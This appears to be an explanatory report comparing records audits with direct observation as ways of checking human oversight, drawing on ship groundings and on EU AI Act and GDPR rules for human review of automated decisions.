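- **Loran-C.** This older system fixed a ship's position by radio signals from stations on land. After the grounding, the Loran-C receiver showed the ship where it really was, and investigators found no sign that it had malfunctioned earlier.
- **Echo sounder.** The alarm was normally set to go off when there was less than 3 metres of water under the keel. On this voyage it was at 0 metres, the setting for use in harbour, which made it useless. At the usual setting it might have warned the second officer as much as 40 minutes before the grounding.
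- **Radar.** The second officer was using one radar, on a six-mile range. Moments before the impact the master switched on the other, set it to 12 miles and saw Nantucket less than ten miles away.
- **Lookouts.** From about 2030 the lookouts reported a yellow light and then several high red lights, which were on radio towers on Nantucket and not normally visible from the traffic lanes. Later they reported a flashing red light and, a few minutes after 2210, blue and white water dead ahead. The second officer acknowledged the reports and did nothing.

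The chief officer testified that he had compared the GPS with the Loran-C at 1700 and 1800, and that the Loran-C position was about a mile to the southeast. This is hard to reconcile with the average rate of drift, which would have put the two positions about 14 miles apart by 1700, with the Loran-C position to the west. The NTSB concluded that the officers had not been deliberately cross-checking the two systems. An overseer's statement that a check took place is therefore weak evidence that it did.

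Experienced officers trusted the GPS because it had been reliable for three and a half years, and when it did fail, the position alarm had usually gone off. Until the company moved the antenna in February 1995, obstructions often blocked the antenna's view of the satellites, which made the displayed position jump. The officers learned from these episodes that a silent alarm meant a good position. That was true for jumps, but the alarm could not detect that the receiver had switched to dead reckoning. The NTSB describes this as "primary/backup inversion", a term from the aviation researchers Wiener and Curry. The letters on the receiver's screen were the primary indicator and the alarm was the backup, but the officers relied on the backup alone.

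The second officer had joined the ship less than six weeks earlier. He had three weeks of on-the-job training and no exam, and since he learned the system while it was working normally, he had probably seen very few faults. In its finding on the probable cause, NTSB attributed the accident not only to him but also to the officers' over-reliance on automation, the company's failure to train them and the design of the bridge system.

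### What an observer could have seen on *Royal Majesty*

The lack of an independent check was visible on any voyage, including the safe ones. An assessor on the bridge could have watched an officer plot a position and asked which instrument it came from. The second officer readily testified that he did not use the Loran-C to verify the GPS. An inspector who saw only the chart would have learned much less, because it showed a tidy row of hourly positions. The company's instructions required regular position checks but did not say what the officers should check the GPS against.

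On the last voyage, a device on the rear wall of the bridge also recorded the fault. It automatically logged the ship's course and speed from the GPS receiver. From 1311 on the first day, every entry showed a speed of exactly 12.7 knots and a course of either 197° or 000°, while the ship was steering about 336°. Anyone who compared a single entry with the compass could have found the problem about 33 hours before the grounding.

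The NTSB concluded that failure modes and effects analysis, a method from aerospace in which designers work through what happens when each part fails, would probably have exposed the bridge system's shortcomings before the ship entered service. It also recommended that manufacturers have the autopilot compare several independent position receivers and warn the crew when their positions diverge. This could have detected drift, unlike the existing comparison of two dead-reckoned positions. The alarm limit would have had to be wider than 200 metres, however, because near Bermuda the GPS and Loran-C positions normally differed by half a mile to a mile even when both were working.

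### HMNZS *Manawanui*, Samoa, 5 October 2024

The crew of *Royal Majesty* did not know anything was wrong until the last few minutes. The officer in charge of *Manawanui*, a New Zealand navy ship, noticed the problem before the grounding and tried hard to correct it, but used controls that the autopilot had disabled.

*Manawanui* was surveying the seabed close to a reef on the south coast of Upolu, Samoa. It steered with azimuth thrusters, which are propellers that swivel to push the ship in different directions. When the ship was "in hand", the levers on the bridge controlled the thrusters. In autopilot, the thrusters kept the ship on a chosen heading, and turning the levers would not change its course.

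The investigators reconstructed the last minutes from the voyage recorder. The times below come from the New Zealand Defence Force's *Court of Inquiry*, which does not name the officers. Besides the officer of the watch, a supervisor was on the bridge to oversee the safety of the survey.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:11:13 | The ship turned onto a heading of 340°, towards the reef, with the officer steering in hand. |
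| about 18:13:08 | The ship went into autopilot. |
| 18:13:36 | The officer and the supervisor discussed machinery breakdown drills and getting the anchors ready. |
| 18:14:47 | The officer moved the levers to turn to starboard, away from the reef. The thrusters did not follow. |
| 18:15:20 | An ECDIS alarm started to sound. Nobody on the recording commented on it. |
| 18:15:53 | The officer turned the levers further and raised the power to about 75%. |
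| 18:15:57 | He told the supervisor that he had "no steering to starboard". |
| 18:16:43 | He ordered the thrusters astern at 80% power. |
| 18:16:55 | The supervisor called the commanding officer to the bridge. |
| 18:17:00 | The power reached 100%, but the thrusters were still pushing the ship ahead. |
| 18:17:20 | The commanding officer arrived and heard that the ship was on full astern and not stopping. |
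| 18:17:59 | The ship struck the reef for the first time, at about 10.7 knots. |
| 18:27:34 | Someone asked about taking the ship "out of auto". |
| 18:27:40 | The crew disengaged the autopilot and regained full control of the thrusters. |

By then the ship was on the reef. The commanding officer ordered the crew to abandon it that evening, and everyone on board got off safely. *Manawanui* later caught fire, capsized and sank.

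The officer told the supervisor about the steering problem 70 seconds after the first failed turn and two minutes before the impact. He had noticed that the ship was not doing what he wanted, but he thought the thrusters had failed. This is mode confusion, in which a person misjudges which mode a system is in and so misjudges what the controls will do. The confusion wasted time, and because the thrusters were still pushing ahead, the extra power meant to stop the ship drove it faster towards the reef. The ship had been doing about 6 knots at 18:15.

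The written procedure for a thruster failure could have helped even though the diagnosis was wrong. Its first step was to switch from autopilot to manual control, and that switch restored the thrusters at 18:27:40. At about 18:15, the ship was still roughly half a nautical mile from the reef. An overseer can sometimes correct a fault without understanding it by following a good emergency procedure, but nobody on the bridge followed this one. The crew had scheduled engineering breakdown drills for that morning and then skipped them because the ship was too close to the reef.

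Some witnesses gave competing explanations of the cause. The Court decided on the balance of probabilities and found no evidence of a loss of power or a steering failure. It worked out which mode the ship was in from the thrusters' recorded movements, since in autopilot the port thruster stays in line with the ship and the starboard one steers.

### Training, qualification and supervision on *Manawanui*

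The supervisor should have been a second chance to catch the error. During the emergency, the supervisor suggested using the bow thruster, then turning the other way and using the wind and sea, and then agreed to go astern. Each suggestion depended on the officer's diagnosis being right, and neither of them is heard asking whether the autopilot was on. The Court found that nobody had clearly defined the supervisor's role and that the supervisor did not understand the ship's operation well enough to oversee the officer. The officer said a question from the supervisor had also distracted him during the survey. The Court thought the question should not have distracted him, but that the supervisor could have asked it at a better time.

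The navy certified officers for each type of ship with a "platform endorsement", which was supposed to show that they understood its systems and handling. Neither the supervisor nor the commanding officer had one, and the supervisor had not completed all the thruster courses. The officer of the watch had one, but the Court concluded that he was not eligible for it because he had not finished the required courses. An inspector who checked only for endorsements would have passed the officer of the watch, even though his mistake mattered most.

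The Court listed training and experience first among the contributing factors, but the evidence is mixed on whether proper training would have prevented the accident. An officer with both the thruster course and an endorsement came to the bridge with the commanding officer about 40 seconds before the impact, and it still took more than ten minutes for anyone to disengage the autopilot. People who arrived during the emergency heard that the ship was on full astern and not responding, and they too looked for a failed thruster.

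Many of the wider failings could have been found in records before the ship reached the reef. The New Zealand Defence Force found that nobody had loaded a navigation plan for the survey into the electronic chart system. It found no evidence that the navy had formally cleared the ship for surveying, and the person in charge of the survey was not qualified to plan it. The ship had also reported 20 personnel deficiencies, which the Court considered high for a crew of 45. An inspector who found these problems would have had reason to stop the survey, but could not have predicted from them that an officer would forget the autopilot.

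An assessor on the bridge might not have done better. Between 18:04 and 18:14, the ship changed between hand steering and autopilot four times, and the Court's account of the recording includes no spoken announcement of any change. The officer had correctly steered by hand for each of the two turns before the fatal one, so he clearly knew how. An assessor could have noticed the lack of announcements and asked him which mode the ship was in, a question worth asking on any ship with several steering modes. But silent mode changes are usually harmless, and an officer who usually answers correctly can still forget. Once the emergency had begun, the clearest sign was the difference between the thruster angle the officer had ordered and the actual angle.

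### *NCL Salten*, Trondheim, 22 May 2025

A sleeping officer cannot cross-check a position or misread a steering mode. His detection and false-intervention rates are both zero, so even a perfectly clear display would not help.

At 5.06 am on 22 May 2025, the 135-metre container ship *NCL Salten* ran ashore at Byneset, near Trondheim in Norway, a few metres from a house. It had missed a turn in the fjord at a reported 16 knots. SWZ Maritime's *Salvage NCL Salten successful ship taken to port* (2025) reports that the second officer told police he had fallen asleep while alone on watch. The Maritime Executive's *Norway Confirms Bridge Alarms Were Turned Off Before Boxship Grounded* (2025) reports that a port state inspection confirmed the watch alarm had been off. The inspectors also found that the ship's safety management system did not meet requirements.

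The captain went off watch at midnight and took the key to the alarm with him, so nobody else could turn it on, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Grunnstøtingen på Byneset*, a report on his court hearing in August 2026. Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kaptein og navigatør tiltalt etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset* reports that the indictment accused him of switching the alarm off. But he said in court that he had forgotten to switch it on because he was preoccupied with a problem involving the cargo and the ship's draught, and that he was still thinking about it when the second officer relieved him.

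The captain pleaded guilty and received a 30-day suspended sentence, according to Teknisk Ukeblad's *Kapteinen dømt til 30 dagers betinget fengsel etter grunnstøtingen på Byneset*. The second officer admits that he fell asleep but denies negligence, and he was still contesting the charge in July 2026, according to NRK's *Kapteinen erkjenner straffskyld for grunnstøtingen i Trondheim* (2026).

Whether the alarm would have prevented the grounding depends on when the second officer fell asleep, which is not publicly established. The Norwegian Maritime Authority said that with the alarm on, the accident might never have happened. The captain's lawyer argued that it could have happened anyway because of the ship's speed. At 16 knots, a ship covers 0.8 nautical miles in three minutes, the alarm interval on *Muros*. With that interval, an officer who dozed off just before a turn could reach the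 shore before the alarm went off, but one who had been asleep for half an hour would have had many alarms by then.

An official investigation report might settle this, but none seems to have been published yet. In July 2026 the Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's list of *Published reports* did not include *NCL Salten*. The available evidence comes from the police, the port inspection, the court case and the press, so it is much thinner than the evidence on *Royal Majesty* or *Manawanui*.

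### *Kairit*, south of the Öresund, 13 October 2024

A near miss seven months earlier also involved a sleeping officer and a disabled watch alarm, and this one was fully investigated. The 95-metre, Maltese-registered cargo ship *Kairit* was taking wheat from Mukran in Germany to Immingham in England. According to *MV Kairit Near-grounding in Danish territorial waters* (2025), by Malta's Marine Safety Investigation Unit, the chief officer took over at midnight for a seven-hour watch.

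At 0505 the ship entered a traffic lane off the southern tip of Sweden and was due to turn about 45 minutes later. At around 0540 the chief officer sent the lookout to make a safety round of the ship and measure the water in the bilges, which was routine when the ship carried cargo. The chief officer, who was sitting in a bridge chair, fell asleep soon afterwards, and the ship missed its turn.

The Swedish traffic service tried to contact the ship and at 0615 alerted its Danish counterpart. The Danes called the ship by radio, sent digital radio alerts and telephoned the company, which also called the ship. Nobody on board answered. At about 0650 the master came up to take over the watch. He found the telephone ringing, the radio alarms sounding and the chief officer asleep. The ship was 1.5 nautical miles off course and heading for the Danish coast, and he turned it away in time.

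The scheduled change of watch saved *Kairit*, since nobody had managed to alert the master. The ship was also travelling at only about eight knots, half the reported speed of *NCL Salten*, and had open water ahead for the hour or so that the chief officer slept. The watch alarm was off, and neither man could remember whether it had been on at any point since departure.

The chief officer's rest records met the international requirements, but on the day before the incident he had probably been awake from about 0700 until 2200 because of cargo work and the departure from port. He then slept for at most two hours before a seven-hour watch. An auditor comparing the recorded hours with the legal minimum would have found nothing wrong, but might have worried after asking when the officer had last slept properly. The Marine Safety Investigation Unit could not establish how well he had slept over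 the longer term, so it did not attribute the incident to chronic fatigue, but it did not rule fatigue out.

The small crew made such nights likely. *Kairit* met its legal minimum of eight people, with the master and the chief officer as the only watchkeeping officers, and it had only eight cabins. The chief officer had one person both to keep a lookout and to make the safety round, so the investigators did not treat the lookout's absence as simple carelessness. Even so, sending the lookout away in twilight left nobody to notice that the chief officer had fallen asleep. According to a post in the gCaptain forum thread *Ship aground in garden near Trondheim, Norway*, the lookout on *NCL Salten* had gone off watch at 04:20, but this is much weaker evidence.

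Unlike the mistake on *Manawanui*, the conditions for this failure were easy to spot. Anyone on the bridge that night could have seen that the watch alarm was off and that, after 0540, the officer was alone. The Swedish traffic service had also called *Kairit* because it was slow to change course when it entered the traffic lane. The chief officer answered and made the turn, but he sounded tired to the operator, and less than an hour later he was asleep. In a written record, this call would look like successful oversight because the officer responded and corrected the error.

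The flag state's inspectors had found numerous deficiencies on the company's ships, while port state inspectors had found relatively few. After the incident, the company added a third watchkeeping officer and made the watch alarm a mandatory item in its internal audits and inspections. These checks will catch a broken alarm or a crew that doesn't know the procedure, but a crew can still turn the alarm on for an audit and turn it off at sea.

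## The case for auditing procedures, certificates and records

Most audits of a ship's bridge take place in port and deal largely with paper. In a records audit, an inspector compares procedures, certificates, checklists and logs with written requirements, and usually looks at some of the equipment too. An officer who has never learned to use the ECDIS, has had three hours' sleep or is relying on a broken alarm may catch almost no errors. The case for records audits is that an inspector can often find such problems long before they cause an accident.

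*CFL Performer* ran onto Haisborough Sand in 2008. ECDIS was the ship's primary means of navigation, yet MAIB found that none of the officers had any training in it. An inspector in any port could have discovered this within minutes by asking for their ECDIS certificates, without watching anyone navigate. The missing endorsements on *Manawanui* were just as easy to find in the navy's records.

Records audits can also cover a whole fleet several times a year, because no assessor has to spend a voyage on board. SIRE, the inspection programme run by the Oil Companies International Marine Forum, was receiving about 1,750 new reports a month in 2018, and the average ship had 2.62 inspections a year (OCIMF, 2018). Its inspectors have the same training and use a standard set of questions, so their results are comparable. Members of INTERTANKO, an association of tanker owners, can compare the number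 of findings on their ships with other members' results, chapter by chapter (INTERTANKO, *Benchmarking & Monitoring*). Two inspectors will normally agree on whether a certificate is on board, but they could easily disagree about whether an officer is attentive. If a certificate is missing, the company also knows exactly what to put right.

### What the inspectors examine

The International Safety Management (ISM) Code requires shipping companies to write procedures for operating their ships safely and to check that crews follow them. The company holds one certificate for its management system, and each ship holds another. The company must also audit its own ships, normally at least once a year. An auditor typically interviews some of the crew and looks at the officers' qualifications, the records of their introduction to the ship's equipment, completed checklists, defect reports and risk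 assessments.

This auditor would have found thorough documents on *Ovit*. The bridge manual explained how to plan a passage, required officers to keep the ECDIS alarms on and gave a formula for the safety contour. The ship's risk assessment listed "Faulty passage plan" as a hazard. The safeguard against it was "Navigational Checklists / Bridge Procedures Guide", which were further documents that somebody still had to follow.

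OCIMF set up SIRE in 1993. Its *SIRE Vessel Inspection Questionnaire* (2018) includes chapters on certification, crew management, navigation and communications, safety management, pollution, security, cargo, mooring and the engine room. Inspectors record "observations" where a ship falls short, and the ship's operator can reply before the report goes to charterers, terminals and port authorities. Each charterer reads the report and decides whether to use the ship. *SIRE Inspections on Oil Tankers* (Grbić, Čulin and Perković, 2018) points out that a tanker does not pass or fail the inspection.

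### The inspections of *Ovit*

The inspectors who visited *Ovit* before the grounding of 18 September 2013 found little wrong with its navigation.

| Date | Inspection | What the inspector reported about navigation |
|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2012 | Internal audit by the ship's managers | Passage planning was "okay", and the officers were familiar with the ECDIS and its functions. |
| 1 November 2012 | Flag state inspection in Malta | The deck officers had no certificates for this model of ECDIS. |
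| 16 July 2013 | Annual safety equipment survey by the American Bureau of Shipping | There were no problems with the navigation equipment. |
| 8 September 2013 | SIRE inspection | A book of sailing directions was out of date and a compass repeater did not work. The passage plan was well prepared, the officers held ECDIS certificates and the bridge manual had detailed ECDIS procedures. |

None of these inspectors could have seen the plan that led to the grounding, because the third officer drew it on 15 September, a week after the SIRE inspection. The second officer was still the ship's navigator when the SIRE inspector came, and the plan the inspector praised may have been good. MAIB adds that all the other inspections took place before the crew of September 2013 came on board.

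This last caveat is doubtful for the equipment survey. MAIB reports that when the ship grounded, the master had been on board for three months, the third officer for five and the second officer for just over six, so all three should have been there in July. The survey was also about equipment, which did not change with the crew, and the ECDIS alarm may already have been silent. In April 2011 the installer certified that the configuration was complete and that the system had worked in a sea trial. If the installer never configured the sound, the certificate was wrong from the start, and every later inspector who relied on it made the same mistake.

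The flag state's finding shows that a records audit can detect missing certificates but not ineffective training. In November 2012 the inspector noticed that the officers lacked a particular certificate. By September 2013 all the deck officers had taken the course, and the SIRE inspector noted their certificates. But they still could not use the system safely, and after the grounding they misread its route check. MAIB concluded that their training had met the international requirements but was ineffective, insufficient or both. The master, for one, had taken the course alongside junior officers, found it embarrassing to ask questions and learned little, which an inspector could not tell from his certificate.

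A missing certificate is much stronger evidence than one that is present. A bridge team probably cannot use the equipment well if none of its officers has been trained, but it may still be unable to if all of them have.

An inspector could have found some of what was wrong with *Ovit*. After the grounding, a port state inspector detained the ship until the ECDIS alarm was working again, and a service engineer repaired it in Dover. The rules already treated a silent alarm as a serious defect. The SIRE inspector had checked the same bridge ten days earlier and found an outdated book, but missed the silent alarm.

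### The investigators' explanation and recommendations

MAIB accepted that audits are a sampling process and that nobody can check every part of a ship's navigation in a reasonable time. Its main explanation was that auditors lacked knowledge. Many have no background in navigation, and those who do may never have trained on ECDIS. An inspector can check a written plan and paper chart corrections by reading them, but checking an ECDIS requires knowing which menus to open and what the settings should be. MAIB thought few auditors had even a basic understanding of the system.

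MAIB made four recommendations about inspection:

- OCIMF and the International Chamber of Shipping should work with ECDIS experts on a set of focused questions for auditors.
- Malta and Britain should propose an inspection campaign in European ports to test navigators' knowledge of ECDIS with a fixed list of questions.
- Britain should promote an annual performance check of every ECDIS that serves as a ship's primary means of navigation, similar to the existing annual check of voyage recorders.
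- *Ovit*'s managers should use audits and assessments to monitor whether their officers' ECDIS training was effective.

The annual performance check would probably have revealed that the alarm was silent, but it would not have revealed that an officer did not know what the alarm meant, so the proposals about knowledge matter more. *Ovit*'s managers also arranged for an outside company to audit navigation on their ships.

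### The audits of *Kaami*

More than six years after *Ovit* grounded, an auditor without ECDIS training again found nothing wrong on a ship, a month before it ran aground on Sgeir Graidach. The ship was *Kaami*, and its company audited it from 19 to 23 February 2020. ECDIS use was on the auditor's list, but according to MAIB's *Investigation of the grounding of the general cargo vessel Kaami* (2021), he did not check the safety contour or whether the functions that scan ahead of the ship were on.

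The auditor was the company's designated person ashore, the manager responsible for monitoring safety on its ships. He had been a master on similar vessels but had come ashore before sailing with ECDIS as the primary means of navigation. He had taken neither the general ECDIS course nor one for *Kaami*'s model. His checklist had no ECDIS-specific items that could have made up for this.

It is unclear whose habits the auditor saw, because the crew joined the ship around the time of the audit. But the new crew did not change the safety contour, so the 5-metre setting was probably already on the screen. An auditor who knew that the contour should be deeper than the ship's draught would have had a good chance of noticing the problem.

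Other audits of the same company had found problems relevant to the grounding. In 2016 its auditors reported worrying practices in voyage planning and ECDIS use, including the safety depth settings, and the company sent a memo to its fleet. It did not add the lessons to its safety manual or its audit checklist, and *Kaami*'s master and chief officer joined the company too late to receive the memo. On 10 January 2020, the classification society DNV GL could not verify that the company had assessed all aspects of fatigue on its ships. Ten weeks later the chief officer, probably fatigued, misunderstood the radio warning that could have prevented the grounding.

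These two findings are some of the best evidence in favour of records audits. An inspector reviewing the company's documents found a weakness that contributed to the accident, and did so in time for the company to act. The company has since adopted a fatigue plan that satisfied DNV GL. MAIB also recommended that the company train its auditors in ECDIS, use independent navigational auditors until they were trained, and make sure it applied the lessons from audits.

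A record can also be out of date. *Kaami*'s bridge notebook held a printed voyage plan, as the company required, but its route differed in two areas from the ECDIS route the ship was following, because someone had changed the electronic version without printing it again. MAIB thought this might reflect a "compliance attitude" in the master, who knew that he needed a printed plan but not why it had to match. Both versions crossed Sgeir Graidach, so the difference did not cause the grounding. But an auditor who read only the printout would have checked the wrong route.

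### Better questions and demonstrations

One reply to these failures is that the auditors asked the wrong questions, and a recent complaint about audit quality suggests that this is still a problem. *Navigational Audit Quality*, published by CHIRP, a confidential reporting programme for seafarers, discusses an independent audit that a reader had submitted as a poor example. The auditor made seven findings about how a crew had kept watch at anchor and rated them all as medium risk. For example, the passage plan was in local time but the voyage recorder was in universal time, and there was "no objective evidence" that the crew had checked the ship's position by taking bearings.

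CHIRP's advisers accepted the findings as accurate but thought the auditor had missed what they meant together. One radar was off, and nothing showed that anyone was checking whether the anchor held, so the crew might not have noticed if the ship had started to drift. The advisers criticised the emphasis on documents over real performance and called for auditors to be trained in bridge behaviour. This is a single case, chosen because someone thought it was bad, so it does not show how common such audits are.

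Focused questions of the kind MAIB proposed would help an inspector who knows little about ECDIS, but crews can prepare for them. GeoGarage (2020), a blog about marine charts, carried advice for officers on the ECDIS questions that SIRE inspectors like to ask. On one model, officers find it easier to plot navigational warnings on a separate chart layer, which the route check and the look-ahead function ignore. An inspector may therefore ask how they make sure the route avoids these dangers. The advice is to "have an answer ready", and the suggested answer is that the officers check manually while planning. An inspector who hears this answer still can't tell whether anybody does the check.

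A demonstration is harder to rehearse. The inspector can ask an officer to open the route check, explain each warning and show where the danger lies on the chart. MAIB's inspectors did much the same on *Ovit* after the grounding, and needed only a single page to find that the officers misunderstood it. The same request on 8 September 2013 would very likely have exposed the problem, whatever route was loaded. But a demonstration tests what officers can do while an inspector is watching, and they may do less on a night watch.

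### SIRE 2.0

OCIMF replaced its old questionnaire with SIRE 2.0 on 2 September 2024. Inspectors now use a tablet to work through "core" questions, which cover the most serious risks, and a rotating selection of others. OCIMF explains that the report can contain separate findings on hardware, process and people for each question. For *Ovit*'s contour alarm, inspectors would have asked whether the alarm made a sound, whether the manual explained how to set it and whether the officer could set it correctly. Of these three checks, the ship would have passed only the one on the manual. Crews also have to show how they would apply a procedure under pressure, according to Riviera's *SIRE 2.0 forces deep rethink for ship crews*.

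Inspections are still done on a large scale under the new system. Riviera's *Over 22,000 SIRE 2.0 inspections have been completed in 12 months* reports that 460 inspectors carried out more than 22,000 inspections in its first year. That is an average of about 48 per inspector.

It is less clear whether SIRE 2.0 finds more. *SIRE 2.0 Initial Experience & Commercial Implications* (2024) put the old average at about five findings per inspection and predicted that it might rise to 20. The increase has been much smaller. In the first 26 inspections in a training company's sample, inspectors marked down 204 items, or about eight per ship, according to *First SIRE 2.0 inspections point to significant challenges for tanker crews* (2024), a report in Air Freight News. An interview in Naftika Chronika, a Greek shipping magazine, about the tanker owners' benchmarking data gives an average of 6.33 negative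 observations in late 2024 and 5.24 in 2025. The 2025 figure comes from more than 7,200 reports on over 3,000 ships.

The content of the findings has changed more than their number. Human factors made up 37% of the negative observations in 2025, or about 1.9 of the 5.24 per inspection, according to Maritime Trainer's *SIRE 2.0 Analysis*, a training vendor's summary of the same data. Inspectors would probably have missed many of these under the old system, which concentrated on hardware and documents. But the old average of five comes from a different source and may not cover similar ships, so the two averages are not directly comparable.

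The decline since the launch is also ambiguous. Negative observations on the core questions fell by 35–40% during 2025, which could mean that operators were improving, as the interviewee believed, or only that crews had learned what inspectors would ask. To tell which, someone would have to compare inspection results with the same ships' later accidents, or with how their officers behave at sea.

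Users are fairly satisfied with the reports. In OCIMF's *SIRE 2.0 Programme Survey 2024/25*, 62% of the companies that commission inspections agreed that the reports accurately describe a ship's safety and operational standards, and 14% disagreed. Among ship operators, 67% thought the reports reflected the condition of their vessels. These are opinions, and few of the commissioning companies responded. Users also complained that inspectors recorded the same issue several times, which can distort the apparent risk. Riviera quotes an industry source who worries about language barriers and inspectors' inconsistent interpretations. The more an inspection depends on judging people, the harder it is to compare ships, and making ships comparable was one of the main reasons for using standard questions.

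### Legal duties of human oversight for AI

European law on AI also relies heavily on conditions that an organisation can document. Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, notice anomalies, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Neither article sets a minimum rate at which overseers must detect errors.

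These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect for many systems in August 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force on 27 July postponed them, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI embedded in products. The delay was partly meant to give companies access to the technical standards and guidelines before the requirements start, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

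The General Data Protection Regulation already restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects on a person. Under guidelines from the European data-protection authorities, an organisation cannot avoid this rule with a token human reviewer. The reviewer's involvement must be meaningful, which means considering the relevant data and having the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice went further and held that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. Judging how strongly a lender's staff draw on the score requires more evidence than its organisation chart.

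The 2025 briefing by the European Data Protection Supervisor sets out conditions for effective oversight, though it offers no legal interpretation. It lists a means of intervening, access to relevant information, the freedom to override the system and "fitting intentions", meaning a sincere commitment to reducing the risks to the people affected. Documents are much better evidence for some of these conditions than for others.

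| Demand | What a document can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer can stop or override the system | The function exists, and the overseer's account has permission to use it | Whether the overseer would use it in time |
| The overseer is competent and trained | Qualifications, attendance and exam results | Whether the overseer can spot this system's errors |
| The overseer has authority | The job description and the formal power to change a decision | Whether managers discourage overrides |
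| The overseer considers the relevant data | Which files the overseer opened, if the system logs this | Whether the overseer compared them with the output |
| The overseer is aware of automation bias | The training included a warning about it | Whether the overseer still over-relies on the system |
| The overseer has fitting intentions | Targets or bonuses that reward careless approval | What the overseer is actually trying to do |

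A Polish system for sorting jobseekers, in use from 2014 to 2019, shows why formal authority can be misleading. The rules let employment advisers override the category that the algorithm assigned. But advisers had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. An auditor who read only the rules would have concluded that the advisers could correct the system.

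The EDPS therefore recommends regular external audits that also examine how much overseers rely on the system, how much time they have and whether the organisation welcomes disagreement. Police in Spain use a system called VioGén to judge how much danger a victim of domestic violence is in, and an audit found that officers departed from its advice only 5% of the time. Like any override rate, this figure cannot show whether the officers rejected the right recommendations.

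Documents are more conclusive when they show that proper review was unlikely. In Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019), a computer matched tax and welfare records and generated debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but internal policies and performance targets prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review. An auditor who read those targets would have had good reason to doubt the checks without observing any.

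## The case for auditing what the overseer does

A crew can record a check that nobody made. On 25 July 2021 the 116-metre cargo ship *BBC Marmara* ran onto the island of Eilean Trodday in the Little Minch, the passage where *Kaami* had grounded sixteen months earlier. The watch schedule, the record of working hours and the deck logbook all listed an ordinary seaman as lookout at the time. But according to MAIB's *Grounding of the general cargo vessel BBC Marmara* (2023), there was no lookout, and the second officer, who had been drinking, was alone on the bridge and asleep. The voyage recorder picked up snoring from 0248, 44 minutes before the impact.

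MAIB found that the crew systematically falsified such records to satisfy inspectors. The crew thought they were too few to maintain the ship and keep a lookout. The company had last audited the ship in October 2020, by video call because of the pandemic, and found nothing wrong. The three navigating officers joined later, so that audit could not have covered them. But MAIB thought even an auditor on board would probably have missed the problem, because the ship was rarely at sea during an audit and the usual documents were false. MAIB suggested that periodic audits of recorder data could show how a crew really keeps watch.

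The main argument for auditing conduct is that an assessor has to watch an officer, on the bridge or in a recording, to know whether they look out of the window or question the plan.

### An assessor on the bridge

In an on-board assessment, an experienced navigator sails with the ship and watches the bridge team work. The Standard Club, a mutual insurer of ships, describes the two phases of its reviews in an article carried by Cyprus Shipping News. In port, the assessor reads the company's policies, examines how the crew plans a passage and checks the bridge equipment. At sea, the assessor records what the officers do, including how they react to events and what distracts them.

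Assessors see habits that no officer would enter in a logbook. *Anticipating assessment* (Vandenborn, 2019) lists some that the club's assessors have witnessed, such as depending on a single navigation aid, skipping routine instrument checks and relying on the autopilot in confined waters. Senior officers on the bridge had often silently approved when inexperienced junior officers did these things. *Royal Majesty* ran aground because its officers depended on a single navigation aid.

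An assessor can also ask officers why they did something and coach them on the spot. The Standard Club finds that many officers know less than they should about important ECDIS and radar settings and are often unaware of it. An officer who is unaware of a gap can't report it in an interview, but it may become obvious when the assessor asks them to change the safety contour.

The Nautical Institute, a professional body for mariners, considers five days on board ideal, because the assessor can then see both day and night watches. The Standard Club sets a minimum of two days. Vandenborn argues that a crew acting for the assessor's benefit will rarely keep it up for more than a couple of hours, but gives no data. Guidelines also tell assessors to assure the crew that nobody will be disciplined, so that people answer honestly.

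The quality of these assessments varies. OCIMF first published *A guide to best practice for navigational assessments and audits* in 2018 in response to the lack of a common standard. An assessor's good opinion of a bridge team is therefore harder to compare between ships than a list of missing certificates.

### The observer effect

People often behave better when someone is watching. *Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes an intensive care unit in São Paulo where sensors registered whether staff cleaned their hands when they should. Human observers recorded 56% compliance in one phase and 65% in another, and the sensors gave similar figures of 51% and 71%. When no observer was present, the sensors recorded only 40% compliance, across more than 26,000 opportunities for hand cleaning. Part of the gap may have other causes, since the sensors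 also ran at night.

Other studies have found the same effect, though its size varies. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* cites gaps between open and covert observation of 7 to 16 percentage points in studies before 2009 and 30 to 34 points in some later ones. Staff also warn each other. An interviewee in *Evaluation of Barriers to Audit-and-Feedback Programs That Used Direct Observation* describes a nurse going into a room to tell colleagues that the auditors were outside and that they should wash their hands.

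Being observed may change behaviour less on a ship than it does with hand-washing, because washing one's hands takes seconds and an on-board assessment lasts for days. It should also affect effort more than knowledge. An officer who normally skips the cross-checks can make them while the assessor is there, but one who misreads the route check will probably still misread it. An on-board assessment is therefore better evidence of skill than of how attentive the officer is on an ordinary night.

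### What a voyage recorder keeps

A recording avoids most of the observer effect because the crew works without a visitor present. Recordings have also become much more useful since the IMO revised its requirements for recorders installed from July 2014. OCIMF's *Recommendations on the Proactive Use of Voyage Data Recorder Information* (2020) explains the changes.

Ship recorders once had to keep only 12 hours of data. Someone had to save the recording soon after a passage or the recorder would overwrite it, and these losses ruined many accident investigations. Newer recorders keep at least 30 days of data. A company can now ask for the recording of a passage that the crew finished weeks ago, when nobody on board knew anyone would review it.

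Newer recorders also store an image of the ECDIS screen every 15 seconds, or nearly 173,000 images in 30 days, and they record both main radars. Older recorders only had to record one, and investigators often found after an accident that it was not the one the officers had been using.

These images are better evidence than a later replay on the ECDIS. Most ECDIS models store the ship's track but not what was on the screen, so a replay shows the track on whatever chart scale and layers the reviewer selects. A reviewer replaying *Ovit*'s track could have chosen the detailed chart of the Varne Bank, but saved images would have shown the coarse one on the chief officer's screen.

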